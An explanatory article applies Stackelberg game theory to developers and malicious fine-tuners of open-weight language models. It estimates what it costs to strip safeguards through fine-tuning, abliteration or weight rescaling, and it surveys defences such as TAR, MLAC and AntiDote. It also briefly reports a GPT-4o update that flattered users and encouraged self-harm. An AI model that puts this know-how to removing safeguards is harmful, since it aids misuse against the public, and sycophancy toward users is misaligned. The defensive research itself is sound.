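# Model Developers Versus Malicious Fine-Tuners: Game Theory, Attacker Costs and the Value of Safeguards

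## The developer, the malicious fine-tuner and the order of their moves

Malicious fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model by someone who wants to use it for harm. Developers usually build safeguards into a language model before they release it, so that it refuses to help with, say, a chemical weapon or an attack on a power grid. Anyone who can train the model further can try to remove those safeguards. The developer must therefore decide how much to spend on protection before the attacker studies the released model and decides whether an attack is worth the effort. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a course of action and a second player observes it and responds. This approach helps developers work out when more spending on safeguards reduces misuse and when it only adds to their costs.

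### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input text into an output. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs trillions of fragments of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next fragment a little better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has about 117 billion weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its training run took 2.1 million hours of work on H100 chips. The finished model is a file of about 65 gigabytes that fits on a single high-end chip.

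Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model to draft contracts. This costs far less than pre-training because the weights already hold most of what the model knows. Refusal training is a similar late stage of training, in which the developer uses examples and rewards to teach the model to decline certain requests. Refusal is therefore a pattern in the weights that later training can overwrite. This can happen by accident. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) note in *A Few Steps Further* that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

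Who can fine-tune a model depends on how the developer releases it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes closed models from open-weight ones. People can use a closed model only through the developer's interface, and the developer can see who uses it and can update, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on. Hosted fine-tuning lies between the two. The customer sends in training examples, and the developer trains the model on its own servers and keeps the weights there. The developer can inspect the examples, refuse the job, or shut down the resulting model later.

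The form of release also determines which safeguards work. Many commercial systems filter requests and answers. These filters help when the model runs on the developer's servers, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who holds the weights can trivially disable them. Once the weights are public, the only technical protections left against such a user are those the developer built into the weights.

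### The players and what each of them sees

The developer moves first, choosing the safeguards, how much to spend on them and how to release the model. The malicious fine-tuner, "the attacker" for short, moves second. With open weights, the attacker controls every part of the training that follows, including the data, objective, method and number of updates. The attacker can also do nothing, and much of a safeguard's value depends on how attractive it makes that option.

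Attackers have an easier option than fine-tuning. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) studies "abliteration", in which the attacker removes the internal signal that carries refusal, without any training. The paper describes it as the dominant, low-barrier way to tamper with open models, and public tools automate it. If a developer defends only against fine-tuning, the attacker may use a simpler method instead.

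The two players know different things. Muhamed and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows which defence the developer used and can adapt to it. The developer can only guess at the attacker's budget, skill and purpose. Real attackers will often know less than this assumes, since nobody can tell from the weights alone what it would cost to remove a safeguard. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, which proposes applying Stackelberg games to the auditing and deployment of AI. They call it a conservative design principle, because a policy that holds up when attackers know part of it should also hold up when they know less.

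The order of moves matters most for the length of training, because the developer has to stop training at release and the attacker picks a training budget afterwards. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a durable defence cannot rely on out-training the attacker and has to hold at budgets beyond those its designers tested. They cite an observation from earlier work on attacks against machine learning that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

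Muhamed and colleagues describe an attacker who tries to get the model to answer as many harmful requests as possible while keeping it coherent. In the game, the attacker's payoff is the value of such a model to the attacker, minus the cost of the attack. The developer's payoff is the value of the release, minus the cost of the safeguards (including any damage they do to ordinary usefulness) and the harm from misuse. The attacker's cost in compute, data and skill has to be measured.

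### Why moving first changes the outcome

The developer chooses *d*, and the attacker then chooses *a*. The developer's payoff is *U*(*d*, *a*) and the attacker's is *V*(*d*, *a*). The attacker's best response to *d* is the action *a* that maximizes *V*(*d*, *a*). The developer anticipates the attacker's response to every possible *d* and picks the *d* that gives the highest *U* after that response. The resulting pair of choices is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

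When a follower has several equally good responses, the usual assumption is that it chooses the one the leader prefers. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) calls this rule strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Under it, an attacker who would exactly break even does not attack. The rule favors the developer, who can often get the same result without it by changing its strategy very slightly.

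A small example with illustrative numbers shows the effect of the order of moves. A release that nobody attacks is worth 3 to the developer. Heavy safeguards reduce this payoff by 1, light ones don't reduce it, and the harm from an attack reduces it by 2. The attacker gains 2 from a working harmful model, minus 1 for stripping light safeguards or 3 for stripping heavy ones. Each cell of the table lists the developer's payoff first.

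| | Attack | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Heavy safeguards | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose first that both choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Light safeguards are better for the developer whatever the attacker does, giving it 3 instead of 2 if the attacker holds off and 1 instead of 0 if the attacker attacks. The attacker can work this out, so it attacks, and each side gets 1.

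The outcome changes if the developer commits first and the attacker sees its choice. If the developer ships light safeguards, the attacker attacks and the developer gets 1. If it ships heavy ones, the attacker would lose 1 by attacking, so it stays away and the developer gets 2. The developer now does better with heavy safeguards, which looked like the worse choice earlier. In this example, their whole value comes from deterring an attack, since they don't reduce the harm from one that goes ahead.

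The developer's payoffs and the attacker's preferences in each row come from a standard game that *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses to explain commitment. Conitzer stresses that the leader must be unable to backtrack and that the follower must see what the leader has done. A promise of heavy safeguards is therefore not enough, because the developer could raise its payoff by 1 by shipping light ones, and an attacker who expected this would prepare to attack anyway. Publishing weights meets both conditions unusually well, since the developer cannot take back a released file and anyone can test it.

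The example also depends on the two sides' interests not being exact opposites. Conitzer notes that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the leader's best commitment is the same cautious strategy it would play if both moved at once. In the example, the attacker is deterred by having to spend 3 on stripping heavy safeguards, and the developer does not gain what the attacker spends.

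Randomising defences, a refinement from the security literature, works badly for models whose weights can be downloaded. Kim and colleagues describe how the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have used Stackelberg games to randomise patrols. In the example above, a developer that used heavy safeguards with a probability of 0.51 would still deter the attacker, and would average 2.49 instead of 2. This works only if the attacker knows the odds but not the result of the draw. Someone who downloads the weights can examine the result on their own disk. A developer can still inspect hosted fine-tuning at random, because it keeps control of the machines.

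### Harmful and still capable

Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the altered model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. The second condition matters because a model that answers dangerous questions with fluent nonsense is of no use to an attacker.

A defence can therefore succeed either by stopping the harmful training from working or by making that training destroy the model's general ability. Zloczower and colleagues call the first strategy anchoring. The developer tries to make training on harmful examples ineffective, or removes the knowledge that such training would build on. They call the second strategy self-destruction. The developer arranges the weights in advance so that training away the model's refusals also makes its general ability collapse.

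A sound test has to measure both how often the model gives harmful answers and how capable it remains. Muhamed and colleagues warn that an attack can appear to have failed merely because it wrecked the model, so the rate of harmful answers is a poor measure by itself. A tester can also make the opposite mistake by counting harmful-sounding text from a broken model as a successful attack. How much lost capability an attacker will tolerate depends on their purpose. Someone who wants fraudulent emails can accept a clumsier model than someone who wants help with a failed laboratory procedure.

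Ordinary refusal training does not stop a competent attacker from meeting either condition. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b before its release by adding a round of training that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with slight changes to the training settings the model could keep its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

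They treated this as the first of two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. The second teaches the model more about a dangerous field, because a model that refuses nothing is still limited by its abilities. They trained gpt-oss on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises with a terminal. Overall, the fine-tuned model still fell short of OpenAI o3, a closed model of the time that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields.

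### Attackers by budget and skill

"The attacker" can be anyone from a bored teenager to an intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, provides the most widely used scale for sorting attackers, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. It defines five levels of operational capacity, each describing a single operation. An operation's level depends on the people, time and money specified in the definitions, and the levels' titles are only a guide.

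| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders |
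| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND drew up these levels for the theft of weights that a developer is trying to keep secret. Its report excludes other misuse and notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Several features of the scale therefore don't apply to open models. Hacking infrastructure, cover from a friendly state and a foothold inside the company all help a thief, but a malicious fine-tuner can download an open model for free. Insiders share the third level with criminal syndicates because of their access, which gives them little advantage when everyone can get the weights.

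The budgets, team sizes and time spans still apply to malicious fine-tuners, as does the cumulative design, in which every level includes the capacities of those below it. The skills need to change from burglary and espionage to experience in training models and the ability to collect suitable data. There is a precedent for this kind of adaptation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the five levels unchanged and reworked the list of attacks to suit the theft of research know-how. RAND's remark about reuse also applies, since an organisation that has already built its tools pays much less for the next attack than the full cost of the first.

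At the bottom of the scale, attackers can use software to make up for a lack of skill. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of "uncensored" variants of open models on the sharing site Hugging Face, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. An amateur with $1,000 can download one of these instead of carrying out the attack.

Wallace and colleagues assume a much stronger adversary, with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to build a model of gpt-oss's quality from scratch. Judged by money alone, this adversary falls between the ceilings of OC3 and OC4. The assumption that it could not build such a model is less secure than it looks. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million, which fits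 inside a seven-figure budget. That figure leaves out data, staff and failed runs, so the adversary probably lacks know-how more than chips.

The game mostly excludes attackers with far more money. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which studies models with a protected core of weights, leaves out attackers who could afford to train or heavily rework a separate harmful model, because protecting the released one would then matter less. An OC5 operation could clearly afford this. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a billion dollars would pay for several such runs. Safeguards inside one open model can change the decisions of people who need that model or one like it.

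### A first move that nobody can take back

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can move again after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than three million times a month and could not be rolled back in this way. A hosting site can take a file down and make it harder to find, but existing copies continue to work and circulate. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that after release it could neither add safeguards against a determined attacker nor revoke access.

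*Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) explains why moving first is normally an advantage. The leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, and can often do better. But this advantage is relative to a game in which both sides move at once, and it assumes the leader can randomise, which a developer publishing a single file cannot do. A developer choosing between open and hosted release is instead deciding whether to move once or keep the option to move again. Open release makes the developer's commitment credible by giving up every later chance to correct a mistake.

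The developer has only one move, so it makes sense to work out the attacker's reply beforehand, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, using its own best training methods, found that the model still did not reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and then published the weights. No outside standard required these tests. Özcan and colleagues object that the decision to release rests solely on each developer's judgment, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without comparable evaluations.

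Even a careful simulation covers only the attacks the developer can think of and carry out at the time. OpenAI's simulated attacker had the methods and chips of mid-2025. A real attacker can wait for better tools and cheaper computing, then fine-tune the same weights.

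## What it costs to remove a safeguard

How well a safeguard deters an attacker depends on what it costs to remove. A simple formula for this removal cost is

*C* = *p*(*g* + *s*) + *D* + *W*

where *p* is the price of one hour on one chip, *g* is the chip-hours in the run that succeeds, *s* is the chip-hours in failed runs and in the search for settings that work, *D* is the cost of the training data and *W* is the cost of skilled labour. The attacker will use the cheapest method that gives a model both harmful and capable, so *C* is the lowest value of this sum across all available methods.

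Attackers pay for *g* again with every model they attack. They can reuse a dataset and training code on the next model, and other people can copy both. Settings carry over less reliably, since a new model or defence usually requires some new searching.

### Defences relative to a training budget

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) judge a defence by how many training steps, or updates, it takes to defeat it. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights once. They assume the attacker cannot afford to train a model from scratch and already has enough harmful examples, so their framework leaves out *D*. A model counts as "immunized" if it meets four conditions.

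The first is resistance. The developer picks a measure of harmfulness and a maximum acceptable score. The proposed maximum is the safeguarded model's score before any attack. Under strong resistance the model never exceeds the maximum, however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance it stays below the maximum for at least *T* steps, and the developer tries to push *T* beyond the attacker's budget. Strong resistance would make the cost of fine-tuning infinite, while weak resistance only raises *g* and *s*. Rosati and colleagues also mention a looser standard, under which the defended model only has to end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but they doubt that this should be called a defence.

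Stability means that the immunized model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Generalisation means that the defence holds against harmful examples the developer did not use to build it. These may come from the same field or a different one, as when a defence built on toxic text faces an attacker training on harmful questions and answers. Trainability means that other people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps. Trainability is optional, because a model that nobody could fine-tune would still resist attackers. But people with harmless projects would then have a reason to break the defence, and an attacker could use whatever they published.

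Recent defences fall short particularly on generalisation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four immunization methods, mostly on image models, varying the harmful data, the training method and the starting weights one at a time. In many cases the immunized model relearned the harmful capability nearly as well as an ordinary one. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests BECON, a language-model defence, for resistance, usefulness and trainability. BECON slowed harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and stronger resistance came with worse overall performance. This is weak resistance, and its value depends on how many training steps it adds and what those steps cost the attacker.

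### Hitting time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give an exact way to count the steps. They fix a harmful dataset and an attack protocol, which specifies the weights the attacker trains, the training algorithm and the size of its steps. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the harmful answers. If *L*(*t*) is the expected loss after *t* updates and ε is a chosen level, then

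hitting time τ = the smallest *t* for which *L*(*t*) ≤ ε

If the loss never falls that far, τ is infinite. For a family of possible attacks, the relevant value is the lowest τ, since the attacker can choose the fastest attack.

The same paper includes a model with a single weight, simple enough to solve by hand. Each update multiplies the loss by (1 − γ)², where γ is the step size, so with a starting loss *L*₀

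τ = ln(*L*₀/ε) ÷ (−2 ln(1 − γ)), rounded up.

In a toy example, an attacker with a starting loss of 0.5, a target loss of 0.005 and a step size of 0.1 needs 22 updates. Making the harmful behaviour ten times harder to reach raises this only to 33, whereas halving the step size roughly doubles it, to 45. The attacker chooses the step size, however, so a defence that relies on small steps has to make large steps wreck the model.

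Some researchers measure behaviour directly instead of using loss as a stand-in. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) counts the fine-tuning steps until a small open model complies with 80% of harmful requests, checking every five steps. Ordinary models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families reached that threshold after an average of 10, 17 and 25 steps respectively.

*DETER* (2026) counts the tokens, or fragments of text, that a model trained on filtered data needs in further training to reach parity. A model reaches parity when it predicts biomedical papers as well as one trained without the filter. *DETER* tries several learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights, and keeps the one that reaches parity fastest. In one set of runs, filtered models of up to about a billion weights needed only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens. *DETER* then reports the resistance of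 other defences as a multiple of that baseline, which is easier to compare across models than a raw count.

### From 300 million tokens to dollars

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology, then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models still scored below an unfiltered one on questions related to biological weapons.

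Under a standard rule, such a run takes six operations per weight per token: two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to change the weights.

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.24 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion such operations a second. At 40% of that peak, a common working assumption, the run takes 8.7 hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $17.

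The real attack took longer. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which have the same peak speed. That is 34 chip-hours, or $68 at the same price, and implies that the chips ran at about a tenth of their peak speed. The rule underestimates the time because it counts only arithmetic, while chips also spend time moving data and waiting for it. Two failed runs of the same length before the successful one would bring the cost to about $200. Doubling the hourly price would double these costs, but they would still be within the $1,000 ceiling for RAND's lowest level of attacker.

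Even $68 may be far too high an estimate for this safeguard, because it is based on how long O'Brien and colleagues ran one attack that failed. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked the more strongly filtered model at different learning rates, aiming for 60% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. At one rate the model was still at 48% after 510 steps, but at three times that rate it passed 60% in about 126. If each step used roughly 33,000 tokens, as in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, the successful run would cost less than a dollar.

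The two results are not quite comparable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, so they removed questions that models could guess. Some of the quick gain to 60% may come from learning the test's quirks instead of biology. Still, the contrast shows how much depends on *s*. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ran each attack three times at each learning rate, so a sweep of five rates takes 15 runs. At 34 chip-hours per run, the sweep would cost $1,020. An attacker can abandon bad runs early, and once someone publishes settings that work, later attackers can skip most of the search.

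### Starting from a model that never learned to refuse

An attacker could also avoid safeguards by taking a raw pre-trained model and teaching it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computing power this takes with the computing power needed to fine-tune an aligned model, meaning one already trained to refuse.

| Route | Training | Chip-hours |
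|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an aligned model, earlier studies | 195 to 2,500 steps | 0.38 to 1.08 |
| Fine-tuning an aligned 3B to 8B model on example answers | 500 steps | 1.00 to 1.83 |
| Fine-tuning an aligned 3B to 8B model by reinforcement learning | 100 steps | 1.33 to 1.83 |
| Instruction-tuning a raw model: Tulu 3-8B | 940,000 examples | 500 |
| Instruction-tuning a raw model: InfinityInstruct-7B | 1.5 million examples | 1,024 |
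| Instruction-tuning a raw model: Orca-13B | 5 million examples | 2,560 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuning takes about 270 to 1,400 times as much computing time as their attack. They divide 500 and 2,560 hours by 1.83 hours, the length of their longest attack run. Dividing by the shortest would give 500 to 2,560 times. The ratio is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because the hours come from three types of chip that differ in speed and Orca is a larger model than the others.

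The ratio is large mainly because fine-tuning is cheap. At $2 per chip-hour, the attacks cost less than $4, while the instruction-tuning runs cost between $1,000 and $5,120. Even instruction-tuning fits within the $10,000 that RAND allows a single professional hacker, at least for computing. If a defence made fine-tuning a thousand times more expensive, the two routes would cost about the same, provided the attacker could find a raw model of similar quality.

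### Steps, tokens, dollars and days

A step is a poor unit of cost because the chip time it takes depends heavily on the training method. In the same measurements, 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model took 1.67 chip-hours, while 500 steps of training on example answers took 1.50. Each reinforcement-learning step took more than five times as much chip time because the model has to write several answers and a second program has to score them before the weights change. One earlier study ran 2,000 steps in 0.38 chip-hours by training a small add-on (called LoRA) instead of all the weights. A defence that holds for 500 steps could therefore have withstood very different amounts of spending.

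Tokens are a better measure, since the six-operations rule converts them into operations once the model's size is known. But a token count leaves out failed runs and anything the attacker does to the weights before training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rescaled some of the weights of the two *Deep Ignorance* models before training them, which required no training itself and left every answer unchanged. After 293 updates, the filtered model scored 69% on its training questions, up from 59% without rescaling and level with the unfiltered model. Rescaling the unfiltered model the other way made it slower to learn than the filtered one, reversing their ranking by steps although neither model's knowledge had changed. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. Their results on questions held back from training are less decisive, since the rescaled filtered model reached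 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, with only three runs of each.

The price of an attack also doesn't determine how long it takes. Spreading a run of 34 chip-hours over eight chips instead of two would cut it from 17 hours to about four at much the same price. But adding chips does little to shorten the weeks that a beginner spends learning to train models. RAND's lowest level allows only several days, so a hobbyist can have enough money for an attack but not enough time.

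### Data and skill

The amount of data an attacker needs depends on what the safeguard removed. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) undid refusals with only 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Feng and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs no example answers, because a scoring program rewards the model for complying. It also damages the model less. In one comparison using LoRA, training on example answers cut a 7-billion-weight model's score on school mathematics from 89% to 50% or lower, while reinforcement learning left it at 88%.

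Teaching a model something it never learned takes far more material. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack come from the WMDP project, which spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, and that truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless papers they used. They add that nobody has worked out how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it can do. In its summary, EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, hopes only that filtering will be enough against attackers who are short of data.

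Skill mostly determines whether an attacker can start, since anyone who can run a short attack can almost certainly run a long one. A defence that only lengthens the run therefore adds little to *W*, while one that forces the attacker to invent a new method adds more. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues built a defence of the second kind, SpecDef, which at high enough settings made ordinary fine-tuning break the model at every learning rate they tried. They also proved that an informed attacker can restore normal training speed by enlarging the model, at a cost proportional to its size. Most of the protection would then depend on the attacker not knowing how to do this.

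Published tools reduce the skill needed to remove a safeguard. The Safety Gap Toolkit, built for developers to test their own models, combines fine-tuning with an automatic search for settings. It can handle models of up to about 300 billion weights on a machine with eight H100 chips. Dombrowski and colleagues had to write separate code for the 405-billion-weight Llama model, so models too large for the tool still require skill.

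Coding agents probably lower *W* further, since much of the work is writing and debugging training code. They would help less with judging whether a model's answers about, say, a pathogen are correct, which an attacker needs to do both when collecting data and checking the result. Researchers could test this directly by giving people with the same limited experience the same model to fine-tune, and comparing the hours they need with and without an agent.

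The table below adds up the costs for an attacker who wants to restore filtered knowledge, first in one model and then in a similar one. The figures are illustrative and assume 34 chip-hours per run at $2 each and labour at $100 an hour.

| Part of the cost | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful run | $68 | $68 |
| Failed runs and search | $952 (14 runs) | $136 (2 runs) |
| Data | $30,000 | $0 |
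| Skilled labour | $16,000 (160 hours) | $1,600 (16 hours) |
| Total | $47,020 | $1,804 |

If a better defence made every run ten times as long, the first attack would cost $56,200, about a fifth more than before, and the second would cost $3,640, about twice as much as before. Slowing down training therefore does little to deter a newcomer who faces a large bill for data and labour, and proportionally more to deter someone who already has both. If the data leaks, every attacker's costs fall much closer to those in the second column.

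### Larger models are worth more to strip

How much an attacker gains by removing safeguards also depends on the model. Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate this capability by multiplying the model's accuracy on the WMDP test by the share of dangerous requests it complies with.

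They measured Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. At 95% compliance, those accuracies would give effective capabilities of 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. With safeguards in place, effective capability stayed below 0.05 for all but one of the models, so a developer who tested only those versions would see almost no sign that the danger grows with model size.

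The cost of computing grows with model size too, but it starts very low. By the six-operations rule, one pass over 51 examples of 500 tokens each would take less than three chip-minutes even on the largest model, although the attacker would need several chips to hold it. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing the refusal signal directly, without training, caused no material loss at any size tested.

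Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two scores is a rough method, because the accuracy score comes from harmless questions and a model may do worse on dangerous ones. They found the same pattern in a second model family, Qwen-2.5. All of these models had only ordinary safety training, which their developers had not designed to survive fine-tuning.

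## Safeguards trained against a simulated attacker

A developer cannot see an attacker's response before release, but many defences simulate one during training. A program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for a few steps as an attacker would, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Repeating this hundreds of times approximately solves a small Stackelberg game in which the developer plays both sides. Researchers call this bilevel training because the attacker's problem (the inner loop) is nested inside the developer's (the outer loop).

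Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 5 on harmful answers at release, which falls to 1 after 64 steps of fine-tuning. A second set starts at 4 and falls only to 3.5 after the same fine-tuning. Training that scores the model only as released would favour the first set, although the second is much harder to corrupt. Bilevel training with a 64-step inner loop would favour the second. But if the second set's loss also falls to 1 after 500 steps, a 64-step inner loop will not detect it.

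### The objective and one update

The best-known version for language models is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In simplified notation, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ × E[*R*(θ′)] + μ × *Q*(θ), where θ′ = attack(θ)

Here θ′ is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over a set of attacks the developer chooses. *R* is a penalty that is high when the attack succeeds, *Q* is a penalty for lost usefulness, and λ and μ weight these penalties. In the game, attack(θ) stands in for the attacker's best response.

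Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to keep attackers from recovering dangerous biological knowledge.

1. The program picks an attack from the set and fine-tunes the model on biology text for 64 steps.
2. Every few steps, it measures *R* on a separate batch of hazardous text. *R* is low when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, which means that it is guessing.
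3. It works out which changes to the weights would lower *R* at each of these points, and averages them.
4. On harmless text, it works out which changes would keep the model's predictions accurate and its internal activity close to what it was before this training.
5. It goes back to the weights from before the attack and applies both changes, with λ at 4 and μ at 1.

The program repeats this 750 times. In step 3, TAR takes a shortcut by treating the attack as a fixed shift and applying the change it calculated at the attacked weights directly to the original ones. The developer therefore anticipates where the attack leads, but not how the attacker's steps would change in response to the defence. An exact calculation would trace how a small change in the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical with billions of weights.

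### From self-destructing models to TAR and AntiDote

The idea is older than today's open chat models. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to make a model so costly to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. For an attacker with a given number of examples, they measured

advantage = best score from the released model − best score from a model with random weights

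with the same budget for trying out settings in both cases. If the advantage is zero or less, the release has given the attacker nothing. They defined a similar measure for computing costs but tested only the one for data.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) used an inner loop of up to 16 steps, with a simulated attacker that also learned its own learning rate. The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a set of professional biographies. The model had to stay good at identifying a person's profession but become useless for identifying their gender. The test attacker tried 50 combinations of settings and trained for up to 1,000 steps, yet did about as badly as if it had started from random weights, regardless of the amount of data. An older method, equivalent to MLAC without the inner loop, gave no visible protection. This is good evidence that simulating the attacker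 during training matters, but only for a tiny model and one harmful task that the developer had defined in advance.

MLAC's penalty is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a large model, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few simulated steps and then stayed low, so the attack still worked. Rewarding spread-out predictions instead kept the loss high throughout the simulation. The researchers then ran up to 26 different attacks on each model, most of them 500 steps long. The scores below are percentages on the WMDP test, where random guessing would get 25. The last column gives accuracy before any attack on unrelated subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

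| Field | No defence | Best rival method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Unrelated subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3, 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2, 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2, 60.7 |

TAR's protection was much stronger than anything before it, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 7.5 to 12.6 points. It did less for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model, and the conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Where TAR blocked access to dangerous knowledge, the attacked model had also lost much of its general knowledge. That hurts an attacker, but it could equally hurt a harmless user whose training data included some biology.

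Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, replaced the simulated training run with a second, smaller network that learns to attack. This network uses the main model's internal activity to generate a malicious LoRA add-on tailored to it, while the main model trains to cancel the add-on's effect. The two train together, so the simulated attacker improves as the defence does. They report that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier methods across 52 attacks and lost less than 0.5% on general benchmarks. If that holds up, AntiDote reduces a model's usefulness far less than TAR does. However, its simulated attacker can only produce small add-ons, while a real attacker can retrain every weight.

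### Four templates

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences and sorted them by aim and by how the developer represents the future attacker in the training loss. Anchoring defences aim to block harmful learning, while self-destruction defences aim to make harmful learning ruin the model. Twelve of the 15 are anchoring defences, including MLAC, even though Henderson and colleagues introduced it in a paper titled "Self-Destructing Models". Sorting by how the developer represents the attacker gives four templates.

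All four start from an ordinary alignment loss, *L*ₐ, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. In the table, *H* is the loss on harmful answers, *B* is the loss on harmless tasks, δ is a small change to the model, and α, β and λ are weights.

| Template | Training loss | The attacker it is built for | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | worst *L*ₐ(θ + δ) over small δ, plus λ*B*(θ) | Stays close to the released weights | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
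| Information removal | *L*ₐ(θ) − β*H*(θ) + α × purge(θ) | Relies on the features that the developer scrambled | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | *L*ₐ(θ) + λ*R*(θ′) | Trains for a few steps | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | *L*ₐ(θ) + couple(θ) | Follows the harmful data and accepts the side effects | SEAM, SDD |

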